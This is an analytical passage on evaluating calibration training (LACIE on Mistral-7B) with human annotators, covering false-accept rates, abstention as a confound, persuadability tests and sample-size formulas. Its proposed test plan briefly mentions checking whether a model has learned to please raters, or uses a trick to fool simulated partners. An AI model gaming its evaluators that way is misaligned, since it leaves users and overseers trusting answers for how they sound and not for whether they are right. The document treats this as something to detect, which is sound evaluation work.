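Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested whether LACIE helps people decide which answers to trust. They showed annotators base Mistral-7B's answers to 100 trivia questions from before and after training. Before training, the model had answered half of the questions correctly. The questions were spread evenly over five levels of the simulated listener's confidence, so the test covered both answers that sounded unsure and answers that sounded certain.

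After a qualifying task, five annotators accepted or rejected each answer as if a teammate in a trivia game had given it, and reported whether they already knew the answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded the cases where they did, because an annotator who knows the answer doesn't need to judge by tone. This left 79 answers from the untrained model and 78 from the trained one.

| | Untrained | LACIE |
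|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |

False accepts fell from 32 to 17, which is the reported 47% reduction. The false accept rate fell by 35 percentage points. If all the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that drop would run from about 15 to 55 points, so it is fairly clear that the rate fell, but unclear by how much.

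With only five annotators, the judgements are probably not independent. The two answers to each question also went to different annotators, so part of the difference could arise if stricter annotators saw more of the trained model's answers. Strictness is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because it should also have reduced the acceptance of right answers, which fell by only 3 points. But with 37 right answers per model, the interval for that change runs from a 15-point rise to a 20-point fall, so the test can't rule out a substantial loss of trust in right answers.

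Abstention is a bigger problem for interpreting the result. The trained model declined to answer about a quarter of the questions in the main test, and the human results do not separate abstentions from answers. The human test probably included some, because 47% of the trained model's replies in it were right, which is closer to the model's 45% on all the main test questions than to its 60% on those it answered. If a quarter of the 78 replies were abstentions and the annotators rejected them all, then they accepted 17 of about 21 wrong answers, or 81%. The whole improvement could then come from the model saying "I don't know" more often. That is still useful to a listener, but it would mean that better wording had not helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

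The instructions may also have affected the rates. Annotators gained 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, lost 1 for accepting a wrong answer, and lost 0.5 for rejecting a right one. By the earlier formula, G is 1.5 and L is 2, so an annotator should accept an answer only if it is more than 57% likely to be right. However, they were instructed to reject anything below 50%. The points did not affect their pay, so they had little reason to work out the higher threshold.

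These results all come from one small base model. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did not test the chat versions or the 70B model with people. Band and colleagues' results with human readers are separate but limited evidence that training with a simulated reader can help people.

### Persuadability training has no human test

No test of persuasion-balanced training with human partners appears to have been published. The evidence that it helps models keep right answers and fix wrong ones comes from scripted challenges and arguments written by other models. People and models find different arguments persuasive, so a model that keeps 80% of its right answers against a simulated partner might keep many more or many fewer against a person.

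### A test plan

The following plan combines the useful parts of these studies. The plan is for questions with an answer key. It compares the untrained model, a version trained on correctness alone, and the version trained with a simulated partner. A developer needs the correctness-only version to tell what the partner added.

1. Before involving people, test each model with a simulated partner from a model family that played no part in training or in choosing which version to keep. If the gain disappears, return to the training. If it remains, continue, because a trick can work on several model families.
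2. Choose questions that participants can't answer themselves, and ask after each decision whether they knew the answer. Exclude the known ones, as LACIE's test did. Forbid searching, or allow it for everyone and record the time spent.
3. Have participants state the probability that the answer is right, as well as accepting or rejecting it. Pay them by a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Wen and colleagues warn against treating their participants' confidence ratings as probabilities, because their bonus scheme discouraged people from choosing 50%.
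4. Report the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of right answers rejected. Count abstentions separately, and give both rates for the answers that remain.
5. Reveal the right answer and ask participants to rate the model again. A large drop from the first rating suggests that the model had learned to please them.
6. For persuadability, let the model answer first and then ask a participant to argue for a different answer. Assign a wrong answer when the model is right and the right answer when the model is wrong, in equal numbers. Don't tell participants which they have, because they might argue less hard for an answer they know to be wrong. In half of each group, supply a short source that supports the assigned answer, and correct any false information afterwards.
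7. Record the model's answer after every turn, and report the results for each direction with and without a source.
8. Compare results between groups of participants, for example by dialect or experience with AI, and read the conversations in any group where the model does unusually badly.

Participants also need enough time to check the answers as carefully as real users would. With a three-minute limit, the test measures how convincing an answer looks on a quick read, which may be appropriate for trivia but not for medical advice.

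### How many judgements are enough

Suppose that people accept 76% of the untrained model's wrong answers, as in LACIE's test, and that the developer wants to detect a fall to 60%. This is a more cautious target than the observed 41%, since small studies that find an effect often overstate its size. The usual approximation for the number of judgements of wrong answers per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

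Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With p₁ = 0.76 and p₂ = 0.60,

n = 7.84 × (0.1824 + 0.2400) / 0.0256 ≈ 130.

LACIE's test had 42 such judgements for one model and 41 for the other. Detecting a fall to 41% takes about 27 per model, so the test was large enough for that, but it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a fall to 60%.

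The study must collect more answers than the number of judgements it needs, because some answers will be right and participants will already know the correct answer to some questions. The 100 answers from untrained Mistral-7B yielded 42 usable judgements of wrong answers, so getting 130 would require about 310 answers per model. A model that often abstains would need more.

Showing that people still accept right answers takes a similar effort. If the true acceptance rate is 84% for both models, ruling out a drop of more than 10 percentage points takes about 170 judgements of right answers per model, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test.

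These figures assume independent judgements. If each participant gives m judgements and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the total has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ρ = 0.05 and 20 judgements of wrong answers per person, the factor is 1.95, so the test needs about 250 judgements from 13 people for each model. With five judgements per person, it needs about 156 judgements from 31 people. Five people per model would never be enough at this correlation, because even an unlimited number of their judgements would provide no more information than 5/0.05 = 100 independent ones. Having each person judge both models, on different questions, removes much of the effect of unusually strict or lenient participants.

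To test persuadability, the developer needs to calculate separate sample sizes for conversations in which the model starts out right and those in which it starts out wrong. Before balanced training, Llama-3.1-70B kept 55% of its right answers against a simulated partner. Detecting a rise to 70% with people would take about 160 conversations per model in which the model starts out right. The developer would also need a set in which it starts out wrong. Each conversation gives only one final decision, so this test will cost considerably more than asking people to accept or reject trivia answers.
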